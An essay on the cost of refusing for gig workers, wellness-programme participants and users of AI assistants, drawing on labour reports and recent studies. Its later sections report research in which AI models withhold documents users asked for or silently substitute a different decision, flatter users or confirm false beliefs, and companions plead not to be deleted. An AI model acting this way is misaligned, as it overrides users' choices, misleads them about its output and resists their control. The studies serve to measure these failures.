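An Uber driver has only seconds to accept an offer when it appears on their phone. If they need longer to decide, the offer times out, which lowers their acceptance rate just as declining it would, according to Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates*.

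Drivers haven't always known what they were accepting. Uber (2019) announced a feature that showed a trip's duration and direction in advance, but only to drivers in the upper tiers of its reward scheme who accepted at least 85% of offers. Drivers therefore had to accept many trips without this information before they could use it to choose between offers. American drivers now see more. One told Human Rights Watch that the app shows where a ride is going and how much it pays (*The Gig Trap*, 2025), but Uber declined to give the organisation the full list of factors that determine the pay.

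A driver's acceptance rate covers the last 100 requests that Uber sent to that driver alone. Refusing a request lowers the rate by one percentage point, unless an older refusal drops out of the count at the same time, and the refusal counts until 100 more such requests have arrived. The rate helps determine the driver's tier. Under Uber's (2026) terms for most of the United States, drivers in the Gold, Platinum and Diamond tiers earn 5% more on ordinary trips than those in the lowest tier, and get more offers that no other driver can take first. In California, the 5% starts at Platinum.

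Refusing a trip usually costs a driver very little, but it can be expensive if it takes them below a tier's threshold. Platinum and Diamond drivers who have completed 2,000 trips can get free tuition for an online degree at Arizona State University, for themselves or a relative. If a driver drops to Gold, a student who has already enrolled keeps the benefit for three more months. A driver whose daughter is halfway through her degree may hesitate to decline a short trip, even if the pickup is a long drive away.

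Drivers also worry that refusing trips costs them income in ways they can't check. Uber said in its 2019 announcement that the acceptance rate otherwise had no effect on the trips a driver received. But Human Rights Watch found that Uber's privacy notice lists a driver's likelihood of accepting, judged from past behaviour, among the factors used to match drivers with riders. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes a driver in Britain who rejected two trips, then received nothing and wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver felt indirectly forced to accept the next offer. There may have been few passengers at the time, but a driver who suspects a penalty will behave much as if there were one.

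Cancelling after accepting is riskier than declining. Uber calculates a separate cancellation rate from a driver's last 100 accepted requests, though it tries to leave out cancellations that weren't the driver's fault. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025) lets couriers decline any delivery, but treats an unusually high number of cancellations after acceptance as fraud, for which they can lose their accounts. Refusing is therefore riskiest when the courier knows the most about the job, such as how long the queue at the restaurant is.

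### Ratings and bonuses

Customers can also punish a refusal. A passenger who wants to squeeze a fifth friend into the car may leave one star when the driver says no. In the United States, Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings, so replacing a five-star rating with a one-star rating lowers the average by only 0.008. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, averages the last 50, so the same rating would lower a worker's average by 0.08, although Shipt drops each worker's lowest rating.

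Shipt offers its best-paying orders to the workers with the highest ratings. Elizabeth S., a Shipt worker in Michigan, told Human Rights Watch that she typically made $200 on a Sunday, but made less than $150 one Sunday after two customers gave her four stars out of five. One bad Sunday doesn't prove that the ratings caused the drop. She appealed one of the ratings and lost.

Bonuses can make a single trip worth far more than its fare. Uber offered Cindy L., a driver in San Francisco, $150 for completing 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. The 50th trip therefore pays its fare plus $150, and a driver who has completed 49 with half an hour left risks losing $150 by declining a request. Daniel T., who drives in Orange County, said that approaching deadlines made him accept pickups as far as 20 minutes away. Bonuses for several trips in a row create the same pressure on a smaller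 scale, because one refusal breaks the streak.

Mae D. joined DoorDash in Portland, Oregon, for a $600 bonus that required 250 deliveries in two months. She thought she would miss it if she was picky, so she accepted an order that took her on a 60-mile round trip for $10. The trip cost her $33.60 at the US tax authorities' rate of 56 cents a mile for running a car. Human Rights Watch calculated from her records that, after car costs, she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus, four cents above the local minimum wage, and $8.50 without it. She could have refused the trip, but refusing would have put at risk the bonus that made her other deliveries worthwhile.

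### Pay that changes from trip to trip

A driver can't refuse trips sensibly without knowing what a good offer looks like. Uber used to calculate British fares from time and distance and take a fixed share, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately from trip to trip.

Binns and colleagues measured what happened next using records from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. British data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them, and the drivers used this right through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation.

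| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all time online, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time on the way to a passenger or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Neither measure deducts fuel, insurance or repairs. Pay fell by 14% on the first measure but 3% on the second, so extra waiting seems to explain most of the fall. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay them for this time, so longer waits increase the income a driver loses by refusing a job, even if no rule changes. A driver who declines a £6 trip may now wait unpaid for half an hour before the next one.

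Drivers' results also varied widely around the average. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who did at least as well as before had slightly higher acceptance rates. This could mean that refusing costs money, but the difference was small, and drivers who receive better offers would naturally accept more of them.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Its share tended to be largest on the most expensive fares, where drivers earned less per minute. Drivers can't easily find this out, because the app doesn't show them what each passenger paid and Uber bars them from asking.

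The auditors also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and tested it on the next year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 pay. One trained on 2022 trips scored about −54 on 2023 pay, far worse than guessing the average. One trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 pay, so drivers could probably learn the new system too, though that knowledge could stop helping if Uber changed the system again.

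*Freedom under algorithms* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that this unpredictability matters for refusing because people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee where their choices will lead. In its example, a diner who always orders the healthiest dish but receives a random one has a full menu and no way to use it to improve her health. The article argues that workers can often read a human manager's mood or ask a colleague what the manager is like, but can't do either when software takes over. This probably overstates the contrast, since some human managers are also impossible to predict. The article also doesn't settle how much foresight is enough, and the audit suggests that drivers can regain some of it.

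The audit covers only drivers who requested their data, and they may have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so Binns and colleagues can't say how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay.

### Deactivation

When a platform deactivates a worker, it blocks their account, which ends their access to work there. Some reasons for deactivation are hard to object to, such as drunk driving or sexual assault. Others include an expired document, a photograph that fails an identity check and an average rating below the city's minimum. Uber doesn't list declining offers as a reason in its Colorado policy, but drivers who fear complaints still have a good reason not to refuse passengers' requests.

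In Human Rights Watch's survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 65 were fearful or very fearful of deactivation and 40 had experienced it. Nearly half of those 40 said the company eventually cleared them. The survey is evidence of problems that workers can face, but its figures can't be generalised to all platform workers in Texas, let alone the country. Organisers recruited people through social media and at places such as restaurants and airports. Although 1,028 people opened the questionnaire, Human Rights Watch kept only 127 responses after removing ineligible, unreliable and fraudulent ones. It also couldn't check what people reported about their pay.

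Sandra C., a Shipt worker in Austin, had been late once in more than 60 deliveries that month when Shipt told her over 10% of her deliveries were late. She took the online course Shipt required because that seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her account for not taking it. She had to take the course twice more before Shipt restored her account six days later, and she estimated that she lost hundreds of dollars.

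Washington State gives drivers better protection than most places do. Its law requires companies to notify drivers of a deactivation and allow an appeal, and a drivers' union represents those who qualify. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that between July 2021 and December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned. Companies therefore blocked many people whom they later had to let back in, but the 80% figure can't be applied to all deactivations, because drivers with hopeless cases may not have sought help or qualified for it.

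A driver who wins can claim their average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks for each day they were blocked, plus interest. Someone who made $8,400 in those 84 days could claim $100 a day. But drivers usually prove their earnings with screenshots from the app, and some deactivated drivers can't open it, so they also lose the easiest evidence of what they earned.

Rao and colleagues built FareShare to help with this. Drivers give it permission to collect their trip records, and the union's lawyers use it to produce a claim in about two minutes instead of two or three hours. 178 people signed up during a three-month trial, although security warnings from the platforms frightened some drivers. The union has helped more than 1,400 drivers return to work and recovered about $3.5 million for drivers.

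### Two drivers with the same income

Leila and Tom are invented drivers who each have $3,000 a month after car costs and spend $2,800 of it on essentials. Leila earns all of hers from one app. Tom earns $2,600 in a warehouse and $400 from driving at weekends. Suppose both decline every distant pickup for a month. In a separate month, the app mistakenly blocks each of them for 14 days and doesn't compensate them.

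| | Leila | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Left over after essentials in a normal month | $200 | $200 |
| Bonuses lost by declining distant pickups | $300 | $0 |
| 5% tier reward lost | $180 | $0 |
| Fares lost, after car costs | $70 | $10 |
| Total cost of declining | $550 | $10 |
| Left over in the month of declining | $350 short | $190 |
| Income lost in a 14-day deactivation | $1,400 | $187 |
| Left over in the month of deactivation | $1,200 short | $13 |

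Tom loses no bonuses because he drives too little to qualify for them. He can judge each offer on its merits, as an independent contractor is supposed to. Leila depends on the app for all her income and can hardly refuse any offer. Some real drivers would be even worse off than Leila after a deactivation. In the Texas survey, 44 of the 127 workers said they couldn't cover a $400 emergency.

Leila could protect herself by working for a second app, but reward schemes discourage this. To reach the top tier in a scheme that DoorDash tested, couriers had to accept 70% of offers and complete 100 deliveries in 30 days. This is harder for couriers who split their time between apps or accept only the best offers from each. The scheme therefore makes refusing offers expensive and makes it harder for couriers to build up the other work that would let them refuse.

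Online platforms monitor remote workers, such as teachers and software developers, as well as drivers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey of almost 4,000 of these remote workers by Eurofound, an EU agency, and the European Labour Authority. About 78% said that software tracked their time, and 53% said that it monitored their screens. Between 20% and 27% worked through platforms that immediately suspend or remove people for poor performance, while around a third faced no such sanctions. A valuable skill doesn't guarantee much independence, since more than half of the software developers were under the strictest of the four kinds of control that Eurofound identified.

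Workers aged 50 to 65 faced less of all this. For example, 38% reported screen monitoring, compared with 57% of those under 35. Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputations to get work on less intrusive platforms. If so, they can, like Tom, afford to turn down an arrangement they dislike. But the survey doesn't rule out other explanations, such as older people doing different kinds of work.

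### Why many drivers like the work

Cameron studied ride-hailing for seven years and reported in a 2024 paper that many drivers liked working under algorithmic management and felt that it gave them choices. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver might complete a dozen rides in a typical shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small decision, such as whether to take a trip or move to a busier area.

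Cameron divides drivers' tactics into "engagement", where they generally follow the app's prompts in the hope of earning more, and "deviance", where they try to outwit it, for instance by declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Cameron found that both made drivers feel skilful and kept them working in ways that suited the company, even though one looks like obedience and the other like resistance. Cameron calls this active and enthusiastic participation "consent", and says it can hide serious problems with the work, resulting in a "good bad" job.

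This helps explain how someone can make choices all day without having much control. Leila might decide a hundred times a shift whether to accept, wait or move, yet have no say in her rate of pay or in how many trips earn a bonus. Joseph Raz's man in the pit also has only small decisions to make, though Leila can log off and go home.

Not everyone agrees that drivers consent. Cameron's argument builds on the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied how American factory workers in the 1970s came to cooperate with their managers. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) argues that algorithmic management doesn't produce the kind of consent Burawoy described, because it relies on closer surveillance and opaque decisions. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticises Cameron for implicitly assuming that all drivers can use the deviance tactics. For example,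 Tom can decline five rides in a row to see whether the price rises, but Leila may lose a bonus if she declines two.

Both criticisms seem to describe some drivers fairly, but they don't refute the finding that many others like the job. Most of the drivers Cameron spoke to enjoyed it or at least thought it better than their alternatives. In a national Pew Research Center survey cited by Human Rights Watch, 49% of current or recent platform workers said control over their schedule was a major reason for doing the work.

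Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) tried to measure what control over working hours is worth. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, they used Uber's hourly records to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times. For example, a father might drive for $10 an hour while his children are at school but want $50 to miss their bedtime. If driving pays $20 an hour, he gains $10 for every school hour he works and stays at home in the evening. A job at the same rate that required one school hour and one bedtime hour would leave him $20 worse off than not working, so he would turn it down.

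Chen and colleagues estimated that Uber drivers got more than twice the surplus they would get from less flexible work, where surplus is the difference between what drivers earn and the least they would accept. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017), found that drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay.

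This is strong evidence that drivers value flexible hours. But it predates Uber's recent pay changes and covers only the freedom to decide when to work. A driver who can stop at three to collect the children may still be unable to decline a bad trip at two. The averages also combine people like Leila with people like Tom, though their experiences of the same app may be very different.

A large surplus can even make refusing harder. If the father's only alternative is a job he would turn down, he has a lot to lose when the app blocks his account. He depends on the company for the flexibility that makes the work good for him, so he can like the job and still be unable to refuse what the company asks.

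### When a wellness programme is voluntary

Workplace wellness programmes are closer to Ana's case than Uber's bonuses are. Their stated aim is the employee's own health, whereas Uber's bonuses are meant to get passengers to their destinations, and nobody claims that a distant pickup is good for the driver. An employer may offer a lower insurance premium to staff who answer a health questionnaire, have their blood pressure checked or wear a step counter.

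American law limits workplace wellness programmes because they collect medical information. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking staff about their health unless the answer matters for the job. The Act exempts voluntary health programmes, but doesn't define how much money an employer can attach to taking part before it stops being voluntary.

In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act in workplaces, allowed rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of insuring the employee alone. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued, arguing that people who couldn't afford to lose that much would have to hand over private information. In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the agency had not properly explained why a 30% limit left employees a free choice. The EEOC had taken the number largely from health insurance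 rules, which serve a different purpose.

The judge ruled only that the agency needed a better reason for thinking a 30% penalty wasn't coercive. Any single limit would be hard to justify. Suppose insurance costs $600 a month, so the largest permitted penalty is $180. Marcus, who has $4,000 left over each month, could keep his medical history to himself and hardly notice the penalty. Rosa has $100 left over, so she would have to answer the questionnaire or miss a bill. Separate limits for each person would be fairer, but employers would then have to ask staff about their finances to protect their medical privacy.

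The court removed the 30% limit from the start of 2019. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed a much stricter rule, under which most programmes that ask for medical information could offer only trivial rewards, such as a water bottle. It withdrew the proposal the next month. The disability law still required such programmes to be voluntary, but no figure defined what that meant. Separate insurance rules allow rewards of up to 30% of the cost of coverage for meeting certain health targets, or 50% for programmes aimed at smoking, but an employer that follows those rules could still break the disability law.

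Workers at Yale University sued in 2019 over a wellness programme that charged them $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, if they opted out. Yale settled in 2022, so the court did not rule on whether participation was voluntary when refusing cost that much.

Teachers in West Virginia resisted a wellness penalty without going to court. In 2018 the state's insurance agency for public employees planned to use Go365, an app that awards points for exercise and other healthy behaviour. Employees who didn't take part or earn enough points would pay an extra $25 a month, and their deductible, the amount they pay for treatment before insurance contributes, would be $500 higher. Many teachers were furious at having to report on their private lives to keep their existing terms. The state abandoned the penalty, and the teachers went on strike that February over pay and the cost of their health insurance.

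A teacher who refused Go365 alone would have paid at least $300 a year, and the scheme would have continued. Thousands of teachers objected together, so they ended up paying nothing for refusing. Ride-hailing drivers find it harder to organise because they rarely meet and, in most of the United States, have no legal right to bargain together.

Calling the money a reward makes a programme sound more voluntary, but Rosa's budget is the same whatever the money is called. Any improvement in her health is a good reason to offer her the programme, but it doesn't show that she could have turned it down.

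### What new laws do about the cost of refusing

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) regulates algorithmic management. It requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor them and affect their work and pay. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can demand written reasons and a review. Platforms must also let workers take their ratings with them. Eurofound notes that several of these rights apply whether or not the worker is legally an employee.

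The directive also makes it easier for workers to establish that they are employees. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

These rights affect the cost of refusal in different ways, as do the appeals and back pay in Washington State.

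| Measure | What it does for someone who wants to refuse |
|---|---|
| Information about how software assigns work and sets pay | Explains the cost of refusing without reducing it |
| Written reasons for a deactivation | Explains the decision and makes an appeal easier |
| Human review | Reduces the cost if the reviewer can restore the account quickly |
| A human decision before an account closes | Makes mistakes less likely, unless staff approve whatever the software recommends |
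| Ratings that workers can take elsewhere | Makes the next best platform a better alternative |
| Employee status | Can bring a minimum wage, sick pay and protection from unfair dismissal |
| Back pay after a wrongful deactivation | Repays the loss, though perhaps after the rent was due |

Leila would still benefit from knowing exactly how many offers she could decline before losing her tier. She could save her refusals for the worst trips and stop worrying about penalties that don't exist. But an accurate explanation of a $550 loss doesn't replace the money, and human review may not either. If a reviewer takes two weeks to restore her account, she will already have lost $1,400, and winning the appeal won't help her pay this month's rent unless the company also compensates her.

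On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work. It could eventually help drivers in countries with far weaker laws than Europe's. But it binds only the countries that ratify it, so its adoption alone does not reduce the income any driver loses by refusing.

None of these laws directly addresses the bonus that makes Leila accept a distant pickup. Human Rights Watch recommends that platforms calculate pay by clear and fixed formulas, which would help. For example, Uber could replace a $150 bonus for 50 trips with an extra $3 on every fare. A driver who completed 50 trips would earn the same amount, but declining the 50th would cost the driver the fare and $3 instead of the fare and $150.

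## How handing decisions to an assistant turns into dependence

Leila accepts distant pickups because refusing would cost her a bonus. People can also lose the ability to refuse when they have no money at stake. Suppose Ana had no bonus or insurance discount to lose. She lets her assistant plan the week's meals, likes the results, and stops planning meals herself. After a year or two she is slower at it and less sure of her choices, so she hands over the shopping budget as well. Nobody has threatened her, and the company may never have wanted her to lose the skill.

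As a person hands over decisions, refusing the assistant's help becomes harder because the gap between using it and the next best alternative grows. For many tasks, that alternative is doing them oneself. Suppose planning meals used to take Ana 40 minutes a week and checking the assistant's plan takes 10, so doing without it would take her 30 more minutes. Three years later, planning meals herself would take 70 minutes because she has lost track of prices and recipes, while checking a better assistant's plan takes only 5. The gap is now 65 minutes. Of the 35-minute increase, 30 minutes come from Ana's lost practice and 5 from the assistant's improvement.

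*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites a review by Kim and colleagues that describes a feedback loop in which AI supplies solutions so fluently that people delegate more and more, and their own abilities deteriorate. Loss of confidence can drive the loop too, because someone who wrongly believes she can't plan a week will delegate just as readily as someone who can't. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on chatbots described handing over learning, decisions and emotional work, then feeling their abilities fade. Some knew they were capable but still felt lost without the chatbot. These accounts can't show that anyone's abilities had declined.

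### What people hand over to Claude

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of people handing their judgment over to an assistant. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of distortion. For example, a conversation has potential for action distortion if the user largely leaves Claude to make a decision that involves the user's values, such as whether to end a friendship. A choice between two brands of lentils wouldn't count.

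To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and summarized groups of similar conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but this counts a case as close agreement even if one rating was "moderate" and the other "severe".

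The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude flatters the user or lets a small error pass (1 in 60) | It supports a doubtful belief (1 in 245) | It confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks its opinion on values (1 in 70) | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong (1 in 210) | The user leaves moral judgment to it altogether (1 in 2,100) |
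| Action distortion | The user asks about minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 1 in 6,000 conversations, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce about 17,000 severe cases daily. The risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

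Severe action distortion is described as involving many decisions in several areas of life, which is close to what companies now advertise as a planning assistant. In these conversations, though, people still had to send the messages themselves after Claude wrote them, which gave them a last chance to reconsider.

### Permission and scripts

Some users acted as if they needed Claude's permission. They called it "Master", "daddy" or "guru", asked "can I" or "may I" about basic decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, though some of the "Master" conversations were role play, so the rate probably overstates how many people really felt they had to ask. In other conversations, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, down to "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of the conversations with moderate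 or severe reliance showed no working support from other people.

Other users wanted scripts, and Claude wrote romantic messages for them word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users appeared to send these as written, or nearly so, and came back for the next one. A few later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

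A person with an abusive partner may ask permission because she fears what will happen if she doesn't. These users asked Claude for permission even though they had nothing to fear from it. Anthropic stresses that they actively sought Claude's direction and that Claude gave it. A search for threats or penalties would therefore have found none, though the arrangement could still be harmful.

The study measured the potential for harm and can't show how many people were harmed. Signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action that didn't fit the person's values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude. The study also assessed each conversation separately, so someone who asked Claude to make one small decision in each of 300 conversations could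 be very dependent without any single conversation looking severe. One heavy user could also account for many of the severe cases. Users of other assistants may behave differently.

### Why approval is weak evidence

Companies may not learn from user ratings that people are handing over their judgment. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

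The ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had become more willing to confide in Claude or whether, as Claude made fewer plain mistakes, people sent in fewer complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

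Companies use people's ratings of answers to train a preference model, which then scores an assistant's answers during its training. If people prefer answers that make decisions for them, the preference model might learn to give those answers higher scores.

The researchers tested this with 360 invented conversations, chosen from 3,600 as the most likely to draw a disempowering answer. If a user asked whether to leave a partner, for instance, a plain verdict would count as disempowering, but a question about what the user wants would not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each conversation. The researchers then had a standard preference model pick the best answer from increasingly large sets, which imitates increasingly strong training. For comparison, they used one selector that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them.

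With the standard model, the share of disempowering answers changed little as the sets grew. The model didn't favor these answers the way users' ratings might suggest, but training against it wouldn't fix the problem either. The result depends on what counts as disempowering. Friends often say "leave him" when asked, and few people would call that an attack on anyone's autonomy. The AI grader was also inconsistent, and sometimes changed its verdict on identical advice because the answer added something like "but you know best".

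### Whether skills really fade

Delegation becomes dependence only when people's own ability or confidence declines. The best evidence comes from three randomised trials with 1,222 participants. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some people an AI assistant while they worked on fractions, then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, people who had used the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others. The assistant group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

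This first trial was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that check by getting answers from the assistant. In the second trial, everyone took a short test before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people also did worse alone after using AI.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the second trial, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the gap might reflect differences between the people themselves, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

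The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and nobody forgets how to add fractions that quickly. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, suggests that a sudden drop of this kind may partly reflect lower motivation or the change in conditions. It also describes two studies of people learning something new:

- Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths, some with an unrestricted AI tutor. The tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but those students did 17% worse than the others in an exam without it.
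- 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, and those without it 67%.

The students and developers were only beginning to acquire a skill, so they hadn't lost one. Ana could probably relearn how to plan her meals because she did it for years, but someone who gets an assistant at 16 may never have learned how.

Other experiments found evidence to the contrary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants who had used AI also did no worse than others on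 follow-up questions without it.

Evidence about experienced people over longer periods is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI during colonoscopies. In the three months before, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. But patients differed between the two periods, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effects of relying on AI for decades are still an open question.

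People may not notice a decline in their own abilities, because results achieved with an assistant look like their own. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI help systematically overstated how well they then did alone. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating were much more confident in their work, though it was no better than other people's.

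### Two weeks without an assistant

Researchers can also test dependence directly by taking the assistant away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group spent about as much time working as the one-day group. They became slightly less lonely, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after the break ended, they felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group.

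This encouraging result suggests that many people could still manage without a chatbot. However, the study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out those who felt they couldn't cope without it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Giving up a chatbot is also easier than giving up an agent that tracks when the rent is due.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes but does not test a theory of what happens to people who delegate for much longer. It predicts that unaided ability holds up for some time and then drops sharply once a person passes a "surrender threshold", whereas ordinary forgetting would produce a steadier decline. People could relearn what they had lost faster than they first learned it, but perhaps not by the time they needed it. Researchers would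 have to follow individuals to test this, because averaging people who drop at different times would make the decline look gradual.

In the theory's last stage, "preference inversion", a person wants to keep delegating, can no longer do the task adequately, and denies or plays down the loss. The last two conditions distinguish this from sensible delegation, in which the person could still do the task or knows what she has given up.

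### When past conversations outweigh a new instruction

An assistant that has learned someone's habits may get in the way when they change their mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this "relational schema lock-in", where the assistant's picture of the user from earlier exchanges overrides what the user now asks for.

Yang first collected 118 public reports of related problems, some about AI companions that pleaded with users not to delete them. In a controlled test, six AI models each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive, played by a script, then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the direction of the discussion. The models failed to produce it in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 4 of its 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang asked five of the models for the same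 documents with no earlier discussion, they wrote all 130, so the discussion seems to have caused the failures.

Some models wrote the requested document but changed the decision it announced. In another scenario, a founder talked through a plan to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained an email announcing that decision. Another 36 contained an email announcing a pause or delay instead, and in the remaining 45 the models withheld the email.

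Yang then tested whether people would notice such a substitution. In an online experiment, 360 participants decided to withdraw from an imaginary $10,000 investment and asked an assistant, whose replies Yang had written in advance, for a cancellation letter. Sixty received a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. People who got the wrong letter were no more likely than those who got the right one to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. When the assistant openly objected, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter sent was the one they had asked for.

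The money was imaginary, and participants could ask for changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves. Even among people who received the correct letter, 43% ended up preferring suspension, so many of the 45 may have been content with what they sent. Each history was also a single long exchange, so the effect of years of stored memory is unknown.

Still, this is a serious problem for anyone who relies on being able to change their mind. If Ana decides after three years of polite refusals that she wants to go to Thursday drinks, her assistant might write that she'll "see how the week goes", which her friend would reasonably take as another no.

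### Satisfied users and adaptive preferences

Ana may never try to change course, because she is happy with her life as it is. But if she has forgotten what the alternatives were like, it is unclear how much we can conclude from her happiness.

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person comes to want less because less is available, through a process they neither choose nor notice. This differs from deliberately learning to be content with what one has, and from trying something and disliking it. One test is to make the option available again. A preference based on experience should survive, whereas an adaptive one will tend to fade.

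Suppose Ana's friends have stopped inviting her out, and she says she never much liked drinks anyway. Her indifference is probably sour grapes if she enjoys going once the invitations resume, but probably not if she goes for a month and still prefers to stay at home.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objects to treating people with such preferences as though they couldn't think for themselves. A woman who gives her husband and sons most of the food may see her position clearly and be choosing the best of her bad options. Khader judges a preference by whether it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, whether it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and whether the person would probably change it if conditions improved and they could think it over. By this standard, Ana's liking for early nights is fine however she came by it, but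 losing nearly all her friends would be a concern.

Khader's account has the advantage of not treating harmless adaptation as a problem, since everyone gives up some ambitions and most people are better off for it. But it depends on a view of what flourishing is, and a company could use its own view to justify steering people more. Elster's account avoids this problem, but it requires knowing how a preference formed, which even the person who has it may not know.

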